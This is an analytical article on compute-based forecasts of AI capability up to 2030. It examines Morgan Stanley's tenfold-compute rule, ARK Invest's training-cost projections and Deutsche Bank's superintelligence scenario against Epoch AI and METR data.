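# Forecasts of compute-driven growth in AI capability by 2030, and how far they can be trusted

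## How a compute-based forecast is put together

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) predicts how capable AI systems will be at a future date from the amount of computing power that developers will put into them. Banks, fund managers and research institutes have published such forecasts for the years up to 2030. For example, in *AI's Next Big Leap*, a Morgan Stanley podcast episode of 28 April 2026, the bank's head of thematic and sustainability research, Stephen Byrd, told investors that when developers train a model with ten times as much computing power, its capabilities "go up by 2x". He based this on the previous couple of years, called it a "very clear scaling law", and went straight on to discuss which businesses would gain or lose.

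Turning the rule into a forecast requires estimating how much computing power there will be and deciding what a doubling of capability would look like.

### Compute and its growth

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 had a peak speed of about 10^18 FLOP per second, according to *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI in 2025. At that speed, the cluster would have needed between seven and eight months to train GPT-4. It would have needed more than 3,000 years for a training run of 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI expects by 2030 if the trend holds.

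Epoch AI, an outside group, estimated the GPT-4 figure from the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate "low-precision".

Training compute is used to build a model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time it answers a question or works on a task, so it rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Inference takes the larger share at large developers, 60–80% in the reported figures that Epoch AI collected. Byrd's rule covers only training compute.

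Because compute multiplies from year to year, forecasters count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so an increase from 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP is four orders of magnitude. They also quote growth in several units, which can hide how far apart two trends are. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months, gains log10 g orders of magnitude a year, and after n years has grown by g^n. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026), training compute for frontier language models (the most capable at a given date) has grown 5x a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year, a doubling every 9 months. Over seven years, the first rate gives growth by a factor of about 78,000 and the second about 600, although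 the doubling times differ by only about four months.

It matters which quantity a forecaster extends. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of the institute's findings as of November 2026, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre doubles every 7 months, while spending on compute grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the total stock of chips for a while because each run uses only a small part of that stock, about 2.5% by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. But using the growth rate of chip sales in a rule about training compute, or the reverse, gives a wrong answer.

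### From money to economic effect

In full, the argument is that more spending buys more compute, more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss raises benchmark scores, higher scores reflect greater "intelligence", and greater intelligence produces economic effects. Each step is a separate claim and needs its own kind of evidence.

The evidence for the step from spending to compute comes from budgets, chip prices and construction. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and that the computing power a dollar buys rises about 1.5x a year. Multiplying the two gives a little over 5x a year, which is close to the growth it measures in training compute, though this is a rough check because the periods do not match exactly. Money is also not enough without finished chips and connected power.

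Compute then lowers the loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers train models of different sizes in the same way, measure the loss of each, and fit a formula called a scaling law. Strictly, a scaling law predicts only loss. Byrd used the term for a link between compute and capabilities, which are at least two steps beyond loss in the forecast.

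Predicting scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from loss requires results from many models across a wide range of compute. Such results exist, but they scatter considerably around the trend. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI cites an R² of 0.45 between training compute and score, so compute accounts for a bit less than half of the variation between models. On benchmarks where models still score no better than chance, forecasters have no trend to extend.

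Part of this evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses too little. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for a list of large models, but estimates derived from scores cannot count as evidence that compute raises scores.

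Many forecasters leave out loss and fit scores directly against compute or date. This is reasonable, since people don't choose a model for its loss. But the slope of the fitted line then includes the effects of everything else that changed over the same years, such as better training methods, even though it appears to show the effect of compute or time alone.

The step to "intelligence" is the hardest to support, because it needs a scale on which "twice as much" means something. A model that improves from 40% to 80% on a test has doubled its score, but no later model can double it again. The same two models' scores can also differ by a factor of 1.1 on an easy test and a factor of 10 on a hard one. Anyone who forecasts a doubling therefore has to name the measure and show that it reflects ability beyond the test. Epoch AI forecasts only progress on benchmarks where models are already improving,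 and treats that as a minimum. It says that compute can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, partly because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI.

The last step is to estimate the effect on the economy, which requires evidence about costs, adoption and how tasks depend on one another. A software firm that doubles its programming work does not double its revenue if its sales staff stay the same. Epoch AI built a simple model that includes this kind of dependence and assumes that about 34% of US work tasks can be done remotely. In the model, doubling output in a tenth of those tasks adds 1–2% to gross domestic product (GDP), and doubling it in half of them adds 6–10%. Epoch AI notes that the model does not predict when these gains would occur. As a precedent, it cites the web, where online sales took about a decade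 to match what IT companies had invested in 1999.

The economic results at the end of the chain also affect the spending at its start. Investors will pay for the clusters of 2030 only if they expect AI to earn the money back, so disappointing results in 2027 or 2028 would cut that spending. But financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality, according to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Spending could then keep growing even though each further gain in quality costs far more than the last.

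### A worked example for 2030

A forecast can start from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and assume that training compute grows 4x a year for seven years. Compute then grows by a factor of 4^7, or 16,384, so the largest training run of 2030 would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, that is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or four orders of magnitude. Under the rule that ten times the compute doubles intelligence, this gives four doublings, a factor of 16. Without the rounding, compute grows by 4.2 orders of magnitude and intelligence by a factor of about 19.

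The same calculation at 3x and 5x a year:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth factor, 2023–2030 | Training compute in 2030 | "Intelligence", GPT-4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2,187 | 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 10 |
| 4x | 6 months | 16,384 | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 19 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 78,125 | 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP | 30 |

Epoch AI estimates that growth since 2020 has been 4x to 6x a year (90% interval), so the first row represents a marked slowdown.

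An error in the growth rate of compute has a reduced effect on the forecast, because the rule works on the logarithm of compute. Between the top and bottom rows, compute differs by a factor of 36 but "intelligence" by a factor of only 3. An error in the rule itself is not reduced in this way. With growth kept at 4x a year, the answer for 2030 falls from 19 to between 5 and 6 if ten times the compute multiplies intelligence by 1.5 instead of 2. If it multiplies intelligence by 3, the answer is about 100. A forecaster could get the growth of compute exactly right and still be off by a factor of several, so such a forecast depends mostly on the "2x" and on what it measures.

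The headline multiple also depends on which model the forecast starts from. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any known model when Epoch AI compiled its figures. Five years of 4x annual growth from there leads to 5 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the result above, but the increase in compute is now 1,000-fold and the gain in "intelligence" eightfold. Forecasts for 2030 use both "1,000 times today's models" and "10,000 times GPT-4" to describe roughly the same training run.

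One way to interpret the factor of 19 is to apply the same rule to past models. Forethought puts the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which makes GPT-4's training run 5,000 times larger. Under the rule, GPT-4 is therefore 13 times as intelligent as GPT-2. The gap was plainly large, since GPT-2 produced rudimentary text and GPT-4 could solve fairly sophisticated problems. But it is hard to name a test that would measure the gap as a factor of 13 rather than 5 or 500, and the same will be true of the factor of 19.

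### Inputs, capabilities and economic results

Forecasts of AI in 2030 may predict inputs (spending, chips, power, compute), capabilities (what models will be able to do) or economic results (output, prices, jobs, profits). One kind of forecast can come true while another fails. Power companies can check a forecast of electricity demand against their meters, but checking a capability forecast requires tests, and checking an economic forecast requires years of statistics.

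Journalists often mix claims about capability, inputs and economic effects. *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a short Fortune article about a report by the bank, starts with Musk's belief that ten times the compute doubles a model's "intelligence". It then gives a forecast that the US will be short of 9 to 18 gigawatts of power through 2028, or 12–25% of what the industry needs. Its economic claims are that AI will push prices down and that executives are already cutting staff because of it. Among these claims, the article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPVal, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks. That score is not a forecast, because it measures a model that already existed in March 2026.

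Some of these claims conflict, although on a quick reading they all seem to support one argument. If the power shortfall occurs, developers will have less compute than they planned, and the leap in capability should come later or be smaller. The benchmark score is also not evidence that any firm has dismissed anyone because of AI.

Even when an AI capability arrives on time, its economic results can come much later. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 report, Epoch AI expects AI to change software engineering dramatically by 2030. But it expects few if any of the drugs approved by then to have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years.

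### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario is a claim about what would happen under some condition, most often that a trend continues. The two are easy to confuse in writing about compute because both usually end in the same number.

In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, given the limits on power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. Its analysis largely left out whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's 2025 report gives almost the same figure, about 10^29 FLOP. The summary makes this figure conditional with the words "If scaling persists to 2030", but the report later calls it the "likeliest outcome" that present trends mostly continue, which turns the scenario into a forecast. Epoch AI also combined a forecast with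 scenarios when it projected how many very large models there would be by 2030. It gave a median projection alongside a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario, which differ in the assumed investment in the largest training run and the assumed number of models.

Different evidence would disprove each kind of claim. If investment collapses in 2028 and the largest training run of 2030 uses only 10^28 FLOP, the forecast is wrong, but this does not disprove the feasibility finding or the scenario. The scenario is wrong only if compute grows as assumed and the capabilities it describes do not appear. According to Epoch AI, the most likely causes of a break in the trend are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI systems taking over much of AI research. Automated research could push progress above the trend, so the trend is not an upper limit.

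## Morgan Stanley's forecast of a leap in capability in 2026

Morgan Stanley's forecast is for the first half of 2026, so it can be checked sooner than most compute-based forecasts, which are for 2030. In October 2025 the bank's analysts wrote that AI developers would have about ten times more training compute by the end of that year, and that this might bring a "non-linear" gain in capability in the following six months. They also warned that extra compute might stop producing better models.

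The bank returned to the forecast in a March 2026 report. Lichtenberg's Fortune article covers that report, but Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story, which an editor checked, so the bank's own words are a better source where they are available. Many of them are in two podcast episodes, Morgan Stanley's *AI's Tangible Wins and Disruption* (2026), from 5 March, and another from 27 February.

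### What the bank forecast

On 27 February Byrd said that the five largest American developers had assembled about ten times as much compute to train their current models as they had for the previous ones. He said the new models would be about twice as capable if the scaling laws held. He expected the "big reveal" between April and June, but called this timing "a bit of speculation" based on chip purchases, access to power and comments by a couple of executives. On 5 March he made a weaker claim about compute, saying that "many of the labs" had much more of it and that the increase was tenfold only "in some cases".

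The March report added GPT-5.4's score on the GDPval benchmark and the projected US power shortfall of 9 to 18 gigawatts. It also included a suggestion by Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, that AI systems might begin to improve themselves as early as the first half of 2027.

Byrd's own example of fast progress came from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. Morgan Stanley's February episode has Byrd explaining that the horizon doubles about every seven months, that this trend pointed to a little over eight hours, and that the best new American model had reached about 15. (He described this as how long a model can "act independently", which is not quite right, since a model may finish a 15-hour human task in much less time.)

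This lead is smaller than it looks, because the trend itself would go from 8 hours to 15 in a little over six months. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The full 20% would turn 15 hours into 12 and cut the lead to about four months. METR had reported in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the seven-month trend was already too slow a comparison when Byrd used it.

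It also fits poorly with a forecast about compute. Byrd stressed that developers had not trained these early 2026 models on the larger amount of compute. If so, something else had made them better than expected. The horizon also grows much faster than his rule predicts. At the 5x annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so capability should double every 17 months under the rule, but the horizon doubles every seven. Byrd must have had another measure of capability in mind, but he did not name one.

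Other Morgan Stanley research uses a different rate. *The Ten Laws of AI Investing* (AdvisorAnalyst, 2026) describes a framework by Kandhari, the bank's head of macro and thematic research for emerging-market equities, in which AI capabilities double every four months, leading to systems 250 times more powerful. That is about eight doublings, or 32 months at her rate. Under Byrd's rule, eight doublings require 100 million times as much training compute, which would take more than 11 years at 5x a year. The two analysts must mean different things by "capability".

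### Where the tenfold rule came from

Lichtenberg traces the rule in the bank's report to an interview with Musk. In a 2025 interview for a conference audience, an interviewer asked Musk whether twice the compute would make a model 10% or 100% better. According to Speak AI's machine transcript, *Elon Musk on DOGE, Optimus, Starlink Smartphones, Evolving with AI*, Musk replied that there is "a natural logarithmic function" of compute and that, "for argument's sake", ten times more compute will double the intelligence. He added that this "might be a rough rule of thumb". He gave no data and illustrated the rule with a rise in IQ from 100 to 200.

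His answer contains two different formulas. If intelligence I is a logarithmic function of compute C, then I = a + b × log10 C, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. If each tenfold increase doubles intelligence, then I is proportional to C^0.301 (0.301 is log10 of 2), which is a power law. Both formulas can take 100 to 200 on the first tenfold increase, but they separate quickly:

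| Increase in compute | Logarithmic version | Doubling version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10x | 200 | 200 |
| 100x | 300 | 400 |
| 1,000x | 400 | 800 |
| 10,000x | 500 | 1,600 |

The last row roughly matches the increase in compute from GPT-4 to the largest training run that Epoch AI expects by 2030, so the forecast for 2030 is a factor of 5 or 16, depending on the formula. Morgan Stanley uses the doubling formula, under which the answer to the interviewer's question is that twice the compute makes a model 23% better.

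IQ doesn't help us choose between them, because it isn't a quantity that can double. An IQ score measures how far a person is from the population average, and 200 is almost seven standard deviations above it, which fewer than one person in ten billion would reach.

The bank stated the rule more firmly each time it repeated it. In February Byrd made it conditional on the scaling laws holding. In March he kept the condition but added that "we see every sign that they will." By late April he had dropped the condition, and he still gave no figures. Training experiments can test the exponent, though they measure loss rather than intelligence.

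### What GDPval measures

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Each task is to produce a work product, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet, an urgent-care schedule or a manufacturing diagram. Graders compare the model's product with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model's is at least as good. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, so the professional's was better in the other 17%.

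That is an impressive result, but it does not mean that the model can do 83% of a job. Each task has a defined product, while in many jobs a large part of the work is finding out what a client or colleague needs. The score also treats all losses alike, so a slightly dull presentation counts as much as a spreadsheet with a ruinous error. It does not measure whether a firm can check the output cheaply enough to rely on it.

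The bank's forecast has two further problems. GDPval could not have registered the leap, because a score of 83% cannot double. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, before the period in which Byrd expected the leap.

### The assumptions and their support

Here are the bank's assumptions in order, from the compute to the consequences.

| Assumption | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Developers have about ten times more training compute than for their previous models | The bank's own estimate |
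| They release the resulting models between April and June 2026 | The bank's own estimate, from chip purchases and power access, and executives' remarks |
| Ten times the compute doubles capability | An executive's remark (Musk); later an appeal to past models, without data |
| Models were already beating expectations in early 2026 | Measurement (time horizons, GDPval) |
| The US will be 9 to 18 GW short of power through 2028 | The bank's own model |
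| AI systems may begin to improve themselves by the first half of 2027 | An executive's remark (Ba) |
| AI leads firms to cut staff and pushes prices down | Executives' remarks and a survey for staff; the bank's own prediction for prices |

The forecast depends on three claims: that developers had the compute, that they used it in time, and that it doubles capability. The bank based the first on an estimate, the second on an informed guess about dates, and the third on Musk's rule of thumb. Only the claim about early 2026 rests mainly on measurement, and the forecast does not depend on it.

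### What happened by June 2026

The broadest available test is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best score rose 7.8 points, from 154.7 on 11 December 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. The prior trend was 14 to 15 points a year, which would have added about 7 points over the same period. If the rate had doubled from the prior trend, the best score would have reached about 169.

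The difference between 16 and 14–15 points a year is too small to count as a break in the trend. Each end of the comparison is a single model, and an error of one point in either score changes the annual rate by two points. Progress on this measure was fast, but extending the existing trend, with no theory about a tenfold jump in compute, would have predicted it very closely.

However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two new models had substantially exceeded its trends on cyber tasks. This is the best evidence in the bank's favour, since it comes from an outside evaluator and falls inside the forecast period. But it covers only one field, and Byrd had forecast a doubling of capability in general. He also hadn't chosen a test in advance, and with so many benchmarks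 in use, at least one would probably run ahead of trend in any given half-year.

Time horizons, the measure Byrd had used in February, could not settle the question. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

On 28 April, about four weeks into the period, Byrd said on a Morgan Stanley podcast that his bull case was playing out. Tom Wigg, the bank's head of specialty sales in the Americas, asked him whether the new models meant this, and Byrd answered "Yes! Absolutely", without naming a model or a score. He also said he expected to see the more capable models "through the spring and summer", which runs past the original June date.

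### Why the forecast has no clean grade

The bank used "non-linear" in two senses. Byrd meant a break above the trend when he described the METR result as a sign of "non-linear improvement". In that sense, the forecast was wrong on Epoch AI's index but may have been right in cybersecurity. Wigg, introducing the April episode, contrasted linear thinking with exponential improvement. Time horizons had already been growing exponentially for years, so the forecast in his sense required only that the trend continue, and it came true.

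A threshold, such as a score on a named benchmark by 30 June, would have prevented this. The bank gave none in its public statements, and its research was no more specific when it used the term. In *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026) wrote of capabilities that scale "at a non-linear rate" while explaining a fall in software shares, but gave no number for that rate.

The other obstacle is that developers have not published the training compute of the models concerned. Byrd's claim was conditional, and without those figures outsiders cannot tell whether the condition held. If a new model had ten times the compute of its predecessor and was clearly less than twice as capable, the rule is wrong. If it had only three times the compute, the rule predicts a gain of about 40%, and a modest improvement would count in its favour.

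Morgan Stanley did not assess whether the forecast was right in its summer follow-ups. In Morgan Stanley's *Blind Spots in the AI Infrastructure Selloff* (2026), a podcast of 30 July, Byrd blamed the fall in AI infrastructure shares on technical pressures in the market rather than weak fundamentals. Morgan Stanley's *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026), published on 21 August, again expects capabilities to improve "at a non-linear pace", and quotes Byrd calling the moment "an unusually attractive buying opportunity". The bank's research carries a notice that the bank does or seeks business with the companies it covers and so may have a conflict of interest. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to want the bank to state a threshold for the forecast and publish whether it was met.

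### Claims still open

In March Byrd estimated that the industry would need 74 GW of new US data centres through 2028. Developers had recently built or were building about 10 GW, and another 15 GW had access to the grid. Most of the rest would have to come from unconventional sources such as converted Bitcoin sites, gas turbines and fuel cells. Even with these, he expected the country to be 10–20% short of the data-centre capacity it needs. This roughly agrees with the report's shortfall of 9 to 18 GW, which is 12–24% of 74 GW. In July Morgan Stanley put the need for 2026–2028 at 68 GW, with about 30 GW covered by construction and grid contracts. Byrd said that other sources could close the gap "at least partially" but gave no new figure for the shortfall.

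Ba's claim has an earlier deadline. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What will our kids do?*, quotes the message in which Ba announced his departure from xAI and wrote that self-improvement loops would likely start "in the next 12 months". The article appeared on 12 March 2026, so that period ends by March 2027. The bank's version is "as early as the first half of 2027", which makes its earliest date roughly the same as Ba's latest. Ba also didn't say what would count as a self-improvement loop. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, which would count under a loose definition. A strict definition would require the models to do the research without people. In August Morgan Stanley wrote that self-improvement might speed up progress with little or no additional compute. If that happened, capability would grow faster than any rule based on compute predicts.

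Byrd also said in March that Chinese developers would not be able to keep pace because they lacked chips. By August the bank acknowledged that some small Chinese start-ups had models that rivalled comparable American ones and cost much less to develop. That counts against his claim, although the best American models may not be among the "comparable" ones and could still be well ahead.

The bank's own evidence on jobs is mixed. Lichtenberg reports that in its survey of roughly 1,000 executives in five countries, firms had cut their workforce by a net 4% on average over 12 months because of AI. The survey covered only the sectors where AI is most advanced, and it relied on executives to judge whether AI was the cause. Byrd and colleagues had asked the bank's analysts about a much wider set of companies. The analysts expected the workforce to stay stable over the next one to two years at 2,828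 of them, shrink at 664 and grow at 102. Lichtenberg's accounts give no size or date for the forecast that AI will push prices down, so it is hard to say what would disprove it.

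## Projections by ARK Invest, Deutsche Bank and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Morgan Stanley's analysts looked a few months ahead. ARK Invest, Deutsche Bank and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, have applied similar reasoning to the rest of the decade. All three based their projections on other factors as well as growing compute.

### ARK Invest and the falling cost of training

ARK Invest is an American fund manager that Cathie Wood founded in 2014 to invest in new technology. In its annual outlook, *Big Ideas 2023*, ARK forecast that the cost of training AI models would fall 70% a year until 2030. It gave the example of a model with 57 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-3, trained on 720 times as many tokens (words or parts of words). ARK estimated that training this model would have cost $17 billion at the time and would cost $600,000 in 2030.

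ARK's multiplication is correct. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. ARK's model needs 57 × 720, or about 41,000, times as much, which is 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Dividing $17 billion by 41,000 gives about $414,000 for training GPT-3 once, close to the $450,000 that ARK gave as the cost in 2022. If costs fall 70% a year for eight years, $17 billion becomes about $1.1 million. If they fall 72% a year, it becomes about $600,000.

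ARK confused savings from cheaper compute with savings from using less of it. It put the cost of matching GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, a fall of 69% a year. But $450,000 is also what MosaicML, which sold training services, quoted in 2022 for a model of GPT-3's *quality*. That model had only 30 billion parameters and needed about a third of GPT-3's compute.

A saving of that kind can't lower the cost of ARK's example, because fixing the parameters and tokens also fixes the compute. Only cheaper or better-used chips can lower it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys rises about 1.5x a year. At that rate, a cost of $17 billion in 2022 would fall to about $660 million in 2030, which is 1,100 times ARK's figure.

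A more charitable reading is that $600,000 buys a model *as good as* the one in the example, by whatever method. Nobody can test this without first building the expensive model, but small models give some idea of how fast costs fall. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported in early 2026 that he could match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019, a fall of 60% a year. This supports ARK on the direction and rough size of the trend, but after eight years, the price would be ten times higher with a 60% annual fall than with a 70% one.

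In 2024 ARK raised its projected fall in training costs from 70% to 75% a year, combining a 53% annual fall in hardware costs with a 47% fall from better algorithms (0.47 × 0.53 is about 0.25). The hardware part alone implies that a dollar buys 2.1 times as much compute each year, well above Epoch AI's 1.5 times. After eight years at 75%, training would cost about a quarter of what it would at 70%.

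The cost of training the best models has still risen about 3.5x a year, because developers spend the savings, and more, on larger runs. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 70% a year while the budget grows 3.5x, a developer can afford almost 12 times as much "performance-adjusted" compute as the year before. Falling costs therefore make last year's capability cheap, which helps a firm that wants to run an adequate model, but they don't let a new company train a leading model for $600,000.

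ARK's forecast of model size was, if anything, low. Training the model it projected for 2030 would take 26 times the compute used for Grok 4. If the record for training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, developers will pass that level in 2027.

The 2026 edition of *Big Ideas* makes a much bolder forecast, that the world economy will grow 7.3% a year by 2030. Recent growth has been about 3%, and the fastest sustained growth on record, from 1950 to 1973, averaged about 5%. At 7.3% the economy doubles in ten years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Deriving that growth rate from a training cost curve requires further assumptions about adoption and how much each task matters. ARK's forecast requires more than four extra percentage points of growth every year, so a one-off gain of 6–10%, the larger of the two gains in Epoch AI's simple model, would cover only about two years.

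ARK earns a percentage of the money it manages, 0.75% a year on its flagship fund, so it profits when an exciting forecast attracts investors. Its venture fund also owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. ARK's record on forecasts with deadlines is mixed. In 2018 Wood said that Tesla, long one of ARK's largest holdings, would reach $4,000 a share within five years. Adjusted for a share split, it did so in under three. In March 2021 ARK gave Tesla even odds of achieving fully autonomous driving within five years and forecast a share price of $3,000 for 2025, with $1,500 as the pessimistic case. Those prices are equivalent to $1,000 and $500 after a later split, and the shares did not reach even $500 in 2025.

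### Deutsche Bank's two forecasts

In mid-October 2026, Deutsche Bank seemed to have made two opposite forecasts. According to a headline from the Russian news agency Interfax, *В Deutsche Bank считают, что лучшие ИИ-модели к 2030 году будут "суперинтеллектом"*, the bank believes the best models will be "superintelligence" by 2030. The Taiwanese article *川普改稱超級智慧 德銀：真正的「超級智慧」或許永遠無法實現* (聯合新聞網) reports that the bank's base case is that superintelligence is unachievable.

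Both claims probably come from one report. The bank's research institute published it on 13 October, according to *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪網). *生存还是毁灭？*, by the Chinese financial journalist 张, describes a 20-page document whose title translates roughly as "AI boom or doom: what superintelligence will feel like, and when it will arrive". Interfax attributes both the arrival by 2030 and the possibility that superintelligence never comes to the same report.

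The authorship is less clear. Interfax names only Adrian Cox, a thematic strategist at the bank. 聯合新聞網 and the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Falba ütközhet a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) name both Cox and Azeem Azhar, the founder of the research group Exponential View. Only these two articles include figures on American share wealth, so Cox and Azhar may have written a companion piece. But one report is enough to explain the contradiction, because it contains both a scenario and a base case.

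Deutsche Bank's scenario starts from what Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called the "San Francisco consensus". This is the view, common in Silicon Valley, that scaling and self-improving AI will bring superintelligence by about 2030. As 张 explains, the bank took this view as a premise and worked out what it would mean for investors. Мінфін's *ШІ, який сам ставить завдання* (2026), a Ukrainian article, summarises Cox's account and correctly calls it a scenario. In it, superintelligence would decide for itself what needs doing, and robots could refit a whole factory overnight.

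In the base case, AI stays economically important without any such break. 张 states that the bank did not forecast superintelligence, and 新浪網 reports that the base case for investing in AI doesn't require it. The news accounts disagree about how much further the bank went. Interfax reports that superintelligence may never appear, Portfolio that it is "presumably" out of reach, and 聯合新聞網 that it is impossible. The mildest version is the safest to attribute to the bank, because leaving superintelligence out of a base case is different from predicting that it can't happen.

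The bank is doubtful because it thinks AI systems can't speed up without limit. It considers a path to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps designing better versions of itself. Even a very capable system would have to wait for experiments to finish, check the results and wait for factories to make chips. The bank also points out that AI companies are still hiring programmers rapidly, despite claims that AI agents write most of their code. These are good reasons to expect slower progress than in the scenario, but they don't rule out reaching superintelligence later.

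Portfolio reports that Deutsche Bank defines AGI as matching or beating people at a given cognitive task, and superintelligence as beating them in every intellectual field. Read literally, the first definition would include a chess program. The bank must have a broader standard in mind, since it puts the cost of an AGI training run at hundreds of billions of dollars, but the difference matters to anyone who later has to judge whether AGI has arrived.

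### The arithmetic of the bank's AGI training run

The bank assumed that training an AGI would take 10^30 FLOP. According to 新浪網, doing this in four months would require about 7.8 million Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion.

We can check the compute by working backwards:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

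Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Four months is about 1.05 × 10^7 seconds, so each chip has to deliver 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Nvidia lists a peak of 3.5 × 10^16 for training on a Rubin chip with four-bit numbers. The required speed is 35% of that peak, and the full calculation with these figures gives almost exactly 10^30 FLOP. Because 35% is ordinary for a large run, the bank very likely used Nvidia's listed peak and a utilisation of 35%.

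Four-bit training is the optimistic assumption. Using fewer bits makes each calculation faster but less precise, and developers trained earlier frontier models mostly with 16 or eight bits. At eight bits, a Rubin chip has half the peak speed, so the same run at the same utilisation needs either eight months or nearly 16 million chips.

| | Whole cluster | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered speed | 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second | 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second |
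| Power | 26 GW | 3.3 kW |
| Hardware cost | $900 billion | $115,000 |

No company could buy this cluster today. 新浪網 puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at nearly $800 billion, less than the cluster's price. The bank expects the computing and power equipment to fall in cost to $200 billion, and the training run itself to cost about $20 billion. 新浪網 dates this to 2030 and Interfax only to the 2030s. A fall from $900 billion to $200 billion over four years would require hardware to improve by about 1.46x a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend, so 2030 is the more natural reading. Charging $20 billion for four months' use of a $200 billion cluster implies that the hardware lasts a little over three years.

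At $20 billion for 10^30 FLOP, ARK's model would cost about $260 million in 2030. That is less than half of the $660 million calculated above, but more than 400 times the $600,000 ARK projected.

Interfax reports a second set of figures, perhaps 6 GW and $300–500 billion, and says that America's present AI infrastructure could complete the run in about four years. The 6 GW figure is consistent with the first estimate if the run takes longer, since a cluster of that size using the same chips would need about 17 months instead of four. The cost is less consistent, because 6 GW at the first estimate's price per gigawatt comes to about $210 billion. The higher range may include buildings and power plants.

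Even if this arithmetic is correct, it assumes that AGI requires 10^30 FLOP of training compute. That is 50,000 times what GPT-4 used, and no measurement shows that the threshold is there instead of at 10^28 or 10^33. On that assumption, starting from GPT-4, training runs reach the threshold in late 2029 if compute grows 5x a year and in early 2031 if it grows 4x. Epoch AI thought that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a fifth of the bank's threshold, would likely be feasible by 2030. So even on the bank's numbers, the first AGI would arrive at about the time when the scenario already has superintelligence. The scenario then needs self-improvement to turn AGI into superintelligence almost at once, which the bank doubts.

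### Deutsche Bank's warning signs and its interests

The October 2026 report is too recent to grade, but Cox listed five early signs to watch, which make it easier to grade than Morgan Stanley's forecast. According to 张, the signs are how quickly AI accelerates AI research, whether AI can complete whole jobs, whether compute stays scarce, whether revenue per employee diverges between the strongest and weakest firms, and whether hiring weakens for junior staff and then for more senior staff.

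The bank gave figures for two of these signs. The price of renting a graphics chip for a year had risen by about a third over the previous 12 months. The best AI agent could automate 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance work, up from 2.5% when Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced the index in October 2025. That is very fast progress on a test closer to real work than most, though the best agent still could not automate most of the projects. But the bank set no level at which any of the signs would confirm or rule out the scenario.

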